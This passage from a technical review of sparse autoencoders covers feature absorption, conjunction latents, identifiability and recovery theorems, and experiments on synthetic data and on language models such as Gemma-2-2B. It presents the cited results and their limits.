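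Negative values of t would remove this reassurance. If t is −1 and the strengths are always equal, the parent's new strength is f − g, or zero, whenever the child is present, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent, since f − g would then sometimes be negative. If a real model's child features are always weaker than their parents, the activations don't rule out the absorbed version, and the L1 penalty is lower for it.

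The identity matters for conjunctions because "the in physics" implies both "the" and physics, so it is a child of both. Its direction is fixed only up to adding multiples of its parents' directions. If, in a meta-SAE, a joint latent's direction resembles the sum of its parts, this may reflect which of several equivalent descriptions the autoencoder learned. A less ambiguous test is to apply the earlier interaction formula to average activation vectors instead of output scores. If the model only adds separate directions of constant strength, the result is zero. If "the" is merely stronger in physics text, the result lies along the "the" direction. If the result points outside the plane of the two parents' directions, the model adds something beyond them when both conditions hold.

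### When the atomic dictionary is unique

To get a unique answer, Peng and colleagues assume that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of M atomic directions, with no negative weights and at most K features active at once. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels. If D is the matrix of directions, this means |Dv| ≥ γ|v| for some fixed γ > 0 and every list of weights v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different combinations of K features then always give different vectors, because the difference between their weights has at most 2K nonzero entries. Finally, they assume richness, which means that every set of K features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths.

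The uniqueness theorem applies to every dictionary that meets the cancellation condition and reproduces all the activation vectors exactly. Any such dictionary has at least K active latents on some input. If it has M latents and never more than K active, it must be the atomic dictionary, perhaps in a different order. If it has fewer than M latents, at least 2K of them must be active on some input. For example, if K is 50, a dictionary with even one latent fewer than M must have at least 100 active on some input.

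The theorem does not cover the dictionary in the calculation where the joint latent won, so the two results do not conflict. That dictionary's directions for "the", physics and "the in physics" are linearly dependent, since 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second equals the third. Ordinary sparse autoencoder training does not prevent this. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries meet conditions of this kind. The theorem also concerns the largest number of latents that any input needs, while the L1 penalty depends on the average. A joint latent for one common pair lowers the average without changing the maximum.

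Barez and colleagues describe a way to make such a condition hold by fine-tuning the language model around a fixed autoencoder, so that the model's activations are sparse combinations of well-separated directions. This makes the features identifiable and mostly preserves the model's performance, but the features are those of the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### The recovery principle

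Real dictionaries are probably far too small to hold every atomic feature. The second theorem of Peng and colleagues, the recovery principle, concerns which features a dictionary of limited size will contain. It uses these quantities:

- pᵢ is the prevalence of atomic feature i, the fraction of inputs in the training data on which it is active.
- m is the number of latents in the dictionary, which is smaller than M.
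- T(m) is the total prevalence of all the atomic features that come after the m most common ones.
- η is the required accuracy, any number below 1.
- C is a constant that depends on η, K, γ and the regularity of the data, but not on m or M.

If pᵢ ≥ C × T(m), the dictionary recovers feature i. This means that one latent's direction has a cosine similarity above η with the true direction, and that some latent, with a suitable threshold, fires on the right inputs with an F1 score above η. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses into one measure, where 1 is perfect.

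The proof relies on the fact that a dictionary with a low average error must accurately reconstruct almost all inputs that contain only common features. For a given set of K common features, the inputs fill a K-dimensional region, and Peng and colleagues show that one set of K latents must cover nearly the same region. They then take several sets of features that share only one feature. The matching sets of latents also share only one latent, and its direction must be close to that feature's.

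Suppose the prevalence of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/i², and the dictionary has 10,000 latents. The sum of 1/i² over all ranks above 10,000 is about 1/10,000. The condition becomes 1/i² ≥ C/10,000, so i can be at most 100/√C. With 10,000 latents, the guarantee therefore covers about 100 features, up to a constant factor. Covering ten times as many features requires a dictionary a hundred times larger.

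The theorem guarantees less when the distribution is flatter. With an exponent of 1, as in Zipf's law, it guarantees nothing, because the prevalences in the tail from the 10,000th to the 100,000th feature add up to 2.3 times that of the most common feature. This case may be realistic, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes measurements in which token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1.

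The constant is also very large. In the published proof it depends on K, γ and the other quantities, and for K = 8, the value in Peng and colleagues' simulations, it exceeds 10¹⁸⁰ however well separated the directions are. With a constant that large, the theorem would not guarantee even one feature in any trainable dictionary. Peng and colleagues regard the bound as loose, and their simulated autoencoders recovered far more features than it guarantees. The theorem is useful for predicting the order in which features appear, with common atomic features appearing first and remaining as the dictionary grows. It does not guarantee recovery of a conjunction that occurs a few times per million tokens.

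### The case against invented conjunctions

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with a vocabulary game. Someone with a very small vocabulary looks out of the window each day and usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk. They might invent the word "sidewalktree" to describe this view in one word instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to combine "sidewalktree" with a second invented word, "nosidewalk". They would then have two words, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk", but would need both to describe a lone tree and a third word to describe a lone sidewalk.

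The argument works when the invented word replaces an ordinary one and when trees and sidewalks appear apart often enough. The theorem makes the second condition explicit by requiring each feature to be absent on at least a fixed fraction of the inputs where any other feature is active. The argument is much weaker when the vocabulary already has "tree" and "sidewalk" and has room for another word, which is the situation in the L1 calculation. Adding "sidewalktree" then shortens the most common description and lengthens none, and the only disadvantage is that it takes a place a rarer word could have had.

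A real conjunction feature violates the second condition, because it never occurs without its parts. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for hierarchies in which each parent has two children and exactly one of them is active whenever the parent is. In that case, a large enough dictionary recovers which inputs activate the parent and each child. This theorem doesn't cover "the in physics" either, because that feature has two parents and most occurrences of "the" are not in physics text.

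The hierarchical case still helps explain why a broad latent can disappear and come back as a dictionary grows. Suppose the model has a "pet" feature with the children "cat" and "dog". With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" and fires for all pets. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither fires for all pets. With three, the dictionary can have a separate latent for each feature. Peng and colleagues therefore expect lost parent latents to return in larger dictionaries if the limit on active latents is not too tight. Under an L1 penalty they might not return, because one "pet plus cat" latent incurs a smaller penalty than separate "pet" and "cat" latents. Peng and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong in Anthropic's dictionaries.

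### Linearity, sparsity and training

Exact linearity is the assumption that matters most for rare features. The proof recovers feature i when the dictionary's average squared error is at most a small constant times pᵢ. Error from missing features shrinks as the dictionary grows, but error from any part of the activations that is not a sparse sum of directions does not. For a feature that occurs 2.5 times per million tokens, an error of a few millionths of a typical feature's squared strength would exceed the proof's limit. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained left far more than this unexplained. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt exact linearity: when a layer has too few neurons for the effective number of underlying variables, the best solution distorts them nonlinearly and identifiability generally fails.

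The theorem also assumes that every input has exactly K active features and that the dictionary uses the same limit. Nobody knows K for a language model, and it probably varies between tokens. Simulations suggest that recovery can tolerate some departure from this assumption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under a much stricter assumption, in which almost no input has more than one active feature. This effectively excludes conjunctions, which require at least two conditions to hold at once.

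Finally, the learned dictionary's loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Training may fail to reach that loss, which experiments with known features can test, or the encoder may be incapable of reaching it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the ordinary encoder is too simple to find the solutions that the standard theorems describe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that linear reading can require a wider layer than nonlinear reading. To read back any combination of 100 active features, a single linear map needs a width of nearly 100², or 10,000, up to constants. A search for the sparsest explanation needs only about 1,000 if there are a million possible features. In a layer too narrow for the linear map, an autoencoder could miss features that a better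 search would find.

### How a layer can compute many conjunctions

These theorems don't establish whether models have conjunction features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can detect more pairs of features than it has neurons if few features are active at once. This weakens one reason to doubt that models have conjunction features, which is that 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and a layer doesn't have enough neurons to use a separate one for each pair.

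In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a constant of −1, so it fires when at least two of its features are present. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with a probability of 0.1. About 100 neurons then read both "the" and physics, and the average of their outputs serves as the detector for the pair. These are its typical values:

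| Active features | What the 100 neurons do | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "the" and physics | all 100 output 1 | 1 |
| "the" only | none fire | 0 |
| "the" and chess | the 10 that also read chess output 1 | 0.1 |
| chess and poetry | the one that also reads both outputs 1 | 0.01 |

Every other pair has its own set of about 100 neurons, and each neuron belongs to many sets. The scheme fails when too many features are active. With "the" and 19 other features present but not physics, the average would be about 1.9, more than the 1 that should indicate the pair. The proof covers any fixed number of active features by making the layer wider, and the required width grows very slowly with the total number of features. If the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer, the width grows roughly with the square root of that total. A similar layer can detect conjunctions of three or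 more conditions, and for three, the neurons have a constant of −2.

"Slowly" here applies to very large numbers of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the width for separate inputs contains a factor of log⁸ of the number of features, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The construction shows that features can share neurons in principle, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many neurons a language model would need.

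In this layer, a feature that occurs alone activates no neurons, so the activation vectors after the ReLU consist entirely of patterns for combinations. A dictionary with a latent for "the in physics" and none for "the" would describe them correctly. Bricken and colleagues also trained their dictionaries on MLP activations taken after the ReLU. Their many "the" latents could therefore partly reflect what the layer computes, although real layers certainly also have neurons that respond to single features.

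A layer can compute only a limited number of conjunctions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that, for the tasks they study, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n output features, although the same neurons could store exponentially many. For 10,000 neurons this is roughly 10 million, while a million features form 500 billion pairs. The bound is consistent with the result of Hänni and colleagues, who compute one fixed collection of all pairs, because it applies to a network design that must be able to produce any chosen list of pairs, in any order, by changing its weights. A model that requires particular conjunctions in particular places has to be selective about which it computes, and computing those that hardly ever occur would bring little benefit.

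Training may not find such shared solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) adapts the all-pairs problem to a small network with a trainable readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work on a related task, in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. An early network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, but a later study traced this advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. Trained with squared error on the clean task, the network handled only half the inputs. It shared its neurons among all 100 only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily. With a fourth-power loss, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs.

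Conjunctions can also be readable from a network that hasn't learned them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a linear detector for the conjunction of any two features. The detector adds up the neurons in which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts those in which the signs differ. When both features are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and opposite weights partly cancel, so the first group is more active. When only one is present, the two groups are equally active on average. A detector for "the in physics" could therefore work on an untrained layer. To show that the model uses the conjunction, researchers have to change the activations along its direction and see whether the output changes.

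## Experiments on artificial data with known features

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't count the ones a sparse autoencoder misses. They therefore also train autoencoders on artificial activation vectors. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often and how strongly it occurs, and make each vector by adding up the directions of the features present. The autoencoder receives only these sums, and the researchers can then check how close each latent's direction is to a true one and whether the latent fires on the right inputs. Failure on such data is more informative than success, because the data satisfies the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that every feature is a direction, while real activations may have structure that the artificial ones lack.

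### A hole in a general latent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1. They used 100 million vectors to train an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature.

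The researchers then changed one thing. One of the 5% features (the child) could now occur only when the 25% feature (the parent) was present, just as text about quantum mechanics is always text about physics. The child still occurred on 5% of inputs overall. The autoencoder recovered the two unrelated features as well as before, but the other two latents changed:

| Latent | When it fires | Direction it writes |
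|---|---|---|
| General | the parent is present and the child is absent | parent |
| Specific | the child is present | parent plus child |

In absorption, the general latent does not fire on the cases that the specific latent covers, and the specific latent supplies the parent feature's direction instead.

The sparsity penalty causes this, just as it favoured a joint latent for "the in physics" in the two-dimensional example. Averaged over all inputs, the activations of the correct pair of latents sum to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and those of the absorbed pair sum to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27. Both pairs reconstruct the vectors exactly, so the absorbed pair has the lower loss.

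This is an extreme case because the features have constant strengths. If the parent had strength 1.5 and the child 1, the specific latent would account for only 1 of the parent's 1.5, and the general latent would still fire weakly to supply the remaining 0.5. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption beyond artificial data, in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

The damaged latent fires only on "parent and not child". The researchers never gave that combination its own direction; the latent learned it because of the training objective. The latent is easy to mistake for a good one because it never fires when the parent is absent and catches 80% of the parent's occurrences, for an F1 score of 0.89. Someone who read its strongest examples would probably label it with the parent's name.

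With more children, the condition can become very narrow. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of tokens, and latents for particular contexts absorb 98% of its occurrences. The general latent would then fire on only 0.1% of tokens, in contexts that have no specific latent. A common atomic feature would look like a rare, context-specific one, and a latent labeled "the" would miss nearly all occurrences of the word.

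The specific latent does better because it fires on exactly the right inputs, although its direction is wrong, with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the child's. Absorption is therefore mainly a problem for broad features. But the child in this experiment occurred 5 million times during training, while the invented three-part conjunction, "the" in a question about physics, would occur 250 times in the same number of tokens.

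### Blue squares instead of blue and square

Autoencoders can also merge features when neither implies the other. Anders and colleagues took their design from Olah's example of coloured shapes. In the simplest version, each input combines one of two colours with one of two shapes, such as a blue square. They first used a small network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network stored the two colours as opposite directions and the two shapes as opposite directions at right angles to the colours. If blue points east and square points north, a blue square lies to the northeast.

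They trained autoencoders on these two-dimensional vectors under three conditions:

- **Equal strengths.** Colour and shape always had the same strength. The autoencoders mostly learned diagonal directions, which stand for pairs such as "blue square". Of five training runs with the same settings, only one found even a single true feature.
- **Independent strengths.** Colour and shape each had a random strength between 0 and 1. The autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly, under almost all settings.
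- **Features often alone.** On 75% of inputs, only a colour or only a shape was present. More autoencoders found the true features, but no setting did so reliably.

They also tried penalizing latents for having similar directions, which Till had proposed as a remedy, but neither of two versions helped.

The first result is weak evidence of a fault. Readers of the post pointed out that when the strengths are always equal, every vector lies on a diagonal, so the data give no reason to treat the compass points as the true features. Anders agreed that the autoencoder had not really learned "composed features" in that case.

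On the second dataset, the L1 penalty is also lower for latents along the diagonals, though the difference is smaller. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the activations of latents along the compass points add up to a + b, which averages 1. The activations of latents along the four diagonals add up to 1.41 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The penalty is therefore 6% lower for the diagonal latents, which represent colour-shape pairs, even though colour and shape vary independently.

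In the third dataset, the penalty is lower for the true features. A colour on its own has a penalty proportional to a if it has its own latent, and to 1.41a if two diagonal latents represent it. If the four arrows form an exact cross, the activations add up to 0.63 on average with the true features and 0.77 with the pairs. The penalty therefore does not explain why some autoencoders still missed the true features. Training probably settled on a worse solution. Till noticed a similar problem in the first experiment, where few autoencoders learned directions exactly along the diagonals although this would have given the lowest loss, and suspected that having only two dimensions made it easier for training to get stuck.

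The first two datasets also differ from language in that each feature is present in half of all inputs. Larger experiments are needed to test what happens when features are sparse and differ in frequency.

### Scoring the rarest of 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is closer in scale to a language model. About 34 of its 16,384 features are active at once. The most common feature occurs on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in trees. A child feature can occur only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never occur together.

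In the standard test, a dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features. After the autoencoder trains on 200 million activation vectors, each latent gets an F1 score for how well it detects the true feature whose direction is closest to its own. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest, have the highest average, about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels average 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activation vectors contain information that the autoencoders fail to extract.

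This score reveals little about rare features, because it leaves out any feature that no latent resembles. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that dictionaries of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested how well dictionaries recover rare features. They trained dictionaries with as many latents as features (16,384) and paired each latent with one feature. They then calculated each feature's F1 score on a million new vectors and averaged the scores of the rarest quarter. The table shows averages over three training runs, except in the last column, which shows a single run with improved training. They reported this run for three of the methods.

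| Method | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1, rarest quarter, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 | – |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 | – |

Nearly half of the JumpReLU latents were dead, so they could not detect anything. The improved training resampled dead latents for JumpReLU and Matryoshka. For BatchTopK, it kept each latent's strongest activation in every batch, so that common latents could not displace rare ones. Together with changes to the learning rate and the sparsity, this raised the rare-feature scores substantially, so most of the original failure was avoidable. But avoiding dead latents is not enough, because the autoencoder with an L1 penalty had few of them and still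 scored only 0.52. The natural-gradient method that Vafaii and colleagues propose scores 0.95.

One reason is that training corrects rare latents slowly, because the average adjustment to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature occurs. Vafaii and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least R times as long to correct as the fastest, where R is the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. In this benchmark, R is 800. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales its adjustments, which under simplified assumptions reduces the minimum to the square root of R, or about 28. If the rarest feature were the three-part conjunction, at 2.5 tokens per million, R would be 160,000 and its square root 400.

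Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the previous choices left unexplained. Its high score may not carry over to real dictionaries. In the standard test, where the dictionary is too small, it reconstructed the vectors best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its directions got worse. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

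Even the rarest features in this benchmark are common compared with narrow features in text. They occur in 500 of every million inputs, which is 200 times the rate of the three-part conjunction, and training includes about 100,000 examples of each. Each feature in the trees also has at most one parent, so the benchmark has no features like "the in physics", which would need both "the" and physics as parents. The scores therefore probably overstate performance on rare conjunctions.

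### Near-perfect reconstruction without the true features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found an even larger gap between reconstructing vectors and recovering features. The experiment followed a published plan for mapping when autoencoders recover nested features and when they merge them. It used 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Most features occurred on one input in 32, with strengths between 1 and 2. Some were child features, which occurred on one input in 1,024 and only with a particular parent. Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs, the size of the L1 penalty and the number of latents.

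Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, 20 for each of ten settings. None achieved full recovery, which required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Plascencia also found no merges, defined as latents whose direction was almost exactly a weighted sum of two features' directions.

All 200 autoencoders reconstructed the vectors almost perfectly, with an average squared error of about 0.1% of the vectors' squared length or less. But across the ten settings, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73. The closest of 256 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.35, so the autoencoders had learned something about the features, but not their directions. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches reached a similarity of 0.95.

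In the setting with the highest similarity, doubling the number of training steps raised the similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as researchers normally do, led to about the same result 64 times faster. The speedup made it practical to test all 165 planned settings with 3,300 more autoencoders, which again produced no full recovery and no merge. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but even in the best setting, only 4.6% of features had a match.

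The autoencoders could reconstruct so well because their activations were hardly sparse. In autoencoders with 256 latents, between 75 and 123 were active on an average input, counting even tiny activations, although inputs contained at most about eight features on average. The active latents outnumbered the dimensions, so an autoencoder could rebuild a vector without having found the features that produced it.

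The crowded space also makes the true directions hard to use. If eight features are present, their overlaps with the direction of an absent feature typically add up to an error of about 0.5. About eight of the 248 absent features would then have a reading above 1, as many as are present. A sparse autoencoder calculates its activations in a single step and cannot compare competing explanations, so with a weak penalty, a dense mixture may be the best it can do. The largest penalty tested was only a fifth of the one in the earlier worked examples. A stronger penalty might not help, because the match with the true features was already worse at the largest penalty than at the next largest.

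### What remains of arguments from the optimum

These results limit what we can infer about trained autoencoders from the dictionary with the lowest possible loss. The agenda that proposed the experiment includes a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and the other along the sum of parent and child, assuming the activations are the best possible for each input. The four-feature autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues trained learned this arrangement. In the crowded experiment, no autoencoder merged parent and child in this way, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

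Plascencia points out that this does not prove that training missed the optimum, because the best solution for 256 features and a one-step encoder may differ from the one in the proof. Either way, a calculation for two or three features is a poor guide to a dictionary with many features. This includes the earlier estimate that a common pair displaces a rare feature if the pair is about 16 times as common. The estimate identifies a real pressure on training, but the factor of 16 is not a reliable basis for predicting which latents a real dictionary has. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

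This result doesn't show that dictionaries for language models are equally far from the true features. Plascencia used one set of random directions and a basic autoencoder with no method for reviving dead latents. On the much larger *SynthSAEBench* data, the JumpReLU autoencoder with improved training reached an average similarity of 0.86 between paired latents and features. Plascencia's experiment also can't separate the effects of nesting and rarity, because the nested children were 32 times rarer than the other features. But it does show that low reconstruction error is not evidence that a dictionary has found the true features.

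### Latents that disappear when a word is added

Even with imperfect latents, a dictionary would be easier to use if the set of active latents changed predictably. For example, the latents active on "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should include those active on "shovel" alone, plus some for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) first tested this on artificial vectors made from 70 features. If the dictionary was large enough, the latents active for two features together were close to the union of those active for each feature alone.

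Language models did not behave this way. The researchers built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun in the sentence "This is a …", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the plain noun became inactive once adjectives came before it. This share rose as they added adjectives, and was often higher in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

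Absorption could cause some of this, if a specific latent for yellow shovels replaced a more general one for shovels. But Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that accidental overlaps between directions explain the whole effect. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model may therefore have used that information earlier and represented it differently by the layer they examined.

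Some of these losses may be correct. A latent for nouns directly after "a" should fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". It responds to a conjunction of conditions, that the word is a noun and that it directly follows "a", and this test would count its correct behaviour as instability.

The result still casts doubt on a convenient way to look for rare conjunctions, such as "the" in a question about physics. A researcher could find the latents for "the", for physics and for questions separately, then search for tokens on which all three are active. But the search could miss tokens that meet all three conditions, because some of those latents may be inactive when the conditions occur together.

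## Tests on language models with labelled concepts

Artificial data can't show how well dictionaries work on real models. Researchers can test this by choosing a concept that is easy to check for in text and seeing whether any latent tracks it. A word's first letter suits this well because a simple program can label every token correctly and some letters are much rarer than others. Chanin and colleagues tested all 26 letters on Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and covered every layer at several levels of sparsity.

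Each prompt pairs a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and then gives a new word without its letter. The researchers took the activation vector at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and classifies the word as a match if the sum is high enough. If a probe can detect words starting with S but no latent can, the model has the information but the dictionary has failed to isolate it.

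For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction. One or two latents usually stood out clearly, but they did not match the probes' average F1 score in any dictionary. When few latents were active per token, the letter latents had high precision (most tokens they fired on did start with the letter) but low recall (they missed many tokens that did). When many were active, precision was low and recall was high. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, while others did best with around 30 to 50 active latents.

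### Two latents for the letter L

The best latent for a letter may score low only because the dictionary splits the letter between two latents. In one of the dictionaries, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each detects the letter poorly on its own, but together they cover it well.

Chanin and colleagues found such splits with k-sparse probes, which use only k latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty on large weights, then kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, going from one latent to two raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, every extra latent added less than 0.01. They found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

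Splits like this do little harm because both latents are easy to find and have clear meanings. "Starts with a capital L" is a conjunction of two conditions, the letter and its case.

### Why the S latent misses "short"

Other gaps follow no such rule. In a layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active per token, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word, fires instead.

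Latent 1085 supplies the missing information about the letter S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute about equally along the probe's direction. If the main latent fires with strength 1 and has a similarity of about 0.6, it contributes about 0.6, and latent 1085 contributes 5 × 0.12 = 0.6.

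To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers switched off each latent in turn and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of at least 400. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared. The model had therefore relied on the latent's spelling component rather than on whatever else it represents about "short".

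This is absorption in a real model. It is hard to notice from either latent, because the strongest examples for 6510 all start with S and those for 1085 suggest only the word "short".

Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual strength. In the best dictionaries, this often made the model give the new letter. But these results were averaged over words, and the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may also explain this difference, because switching off the main latent would have little effect if another latent still supplied the true letter.

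### Measured absorption rates

Chanin and colleagues count such cases by starting with the tokens that a probe correctly assigns to a letter. They look among these for tokens on which none of the letter's latents, including any split ones, fire. They then estimate the effect of switching off each active latent. A token counts as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

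Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens as starting with S, and the S latent misses 150 of them. If a single latent clearly supplies the letter on 60 of those, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 are misses but don't count as absorption.

The absorption rate rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. It also varied widely between letters, and the same letter could be affected in one dictionary but not in another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in smaller sets of dictionaries trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, both with an L1 penalty and with TopK.

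These rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out tokens on which two or more latents share the absorbed letter and tokens on which the main latent still fires weakly. The second case is likely to be common. In a further experiment on artificial data, the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent no longer switched off completely. It fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the parent was alone.

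The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. This measure works in any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latent's contribution.

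Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, published newer rates while testing a training method against absorption. They include results for later layers, so their version of the measure probably doesn't depend on switching latents off. These are the rates for two standard designs, with an average of 100 active latents per token:

| Model and layer | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 19.1% | 3.6% |
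| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 14.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The first row averages five training runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. Absorption depends on more than the dictionary design, since the BatchTopK rate is about twenty times higher for Llama than for Qwen. The reason is unclear. Training on twice as much text didn't reduce absorption, and the BatchTopK rate for layer 12 was 21.5% in that run.

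### A parent latent that fades and returns

Peng and colleagues tested their prediction that lost parent latents return in larger dictionaries, using three sets of labels that form hierarchies:

| Labels | Inputs | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Species | 382,781 names for 123,495 species | six levels, from 4 kingdoms to 43 genera |

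The researchers used the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold with the highest F1 score on half of the data, then scored that choice on the other half. Testing on separate data matters because the best of 131,072 latents could fit a small category by luck. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

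Some general latents got worse before they got better. The table shows what share of words with each prefix activated the best latent for "starts with a" in three Gemini dictionaries:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent misses most words with those prefixes. Peng and colleagues list no separate latent for "ah" at that size, and the general latent still fires on every "ah" word. This is the pattern absorption produces. In the largest dictionary, all four prefixes have their own latents, but the general latent also fires on nearly all words with those prefixes.

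The specific latents correspond to conjunctions, since a prefix such as "ab" combines a first letter and a second letter. In the largest dictionary, the latents for the four prefixes fired on 75% to 87% of words with their own prefix and on at most 3% of words with any of the other three. So a dictionary can contain usable latents for conjunctions alongside a general latent for one of their conditions.

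The general latent's recovery is less clearly due to dictionary size. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in those of up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest, so the latent recovered when the limit was also much looser. When they gave smaller dictionaries the same limit of 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. They list no training run with 131,072 latents and only 32 active, which would test whether size alone is enough.

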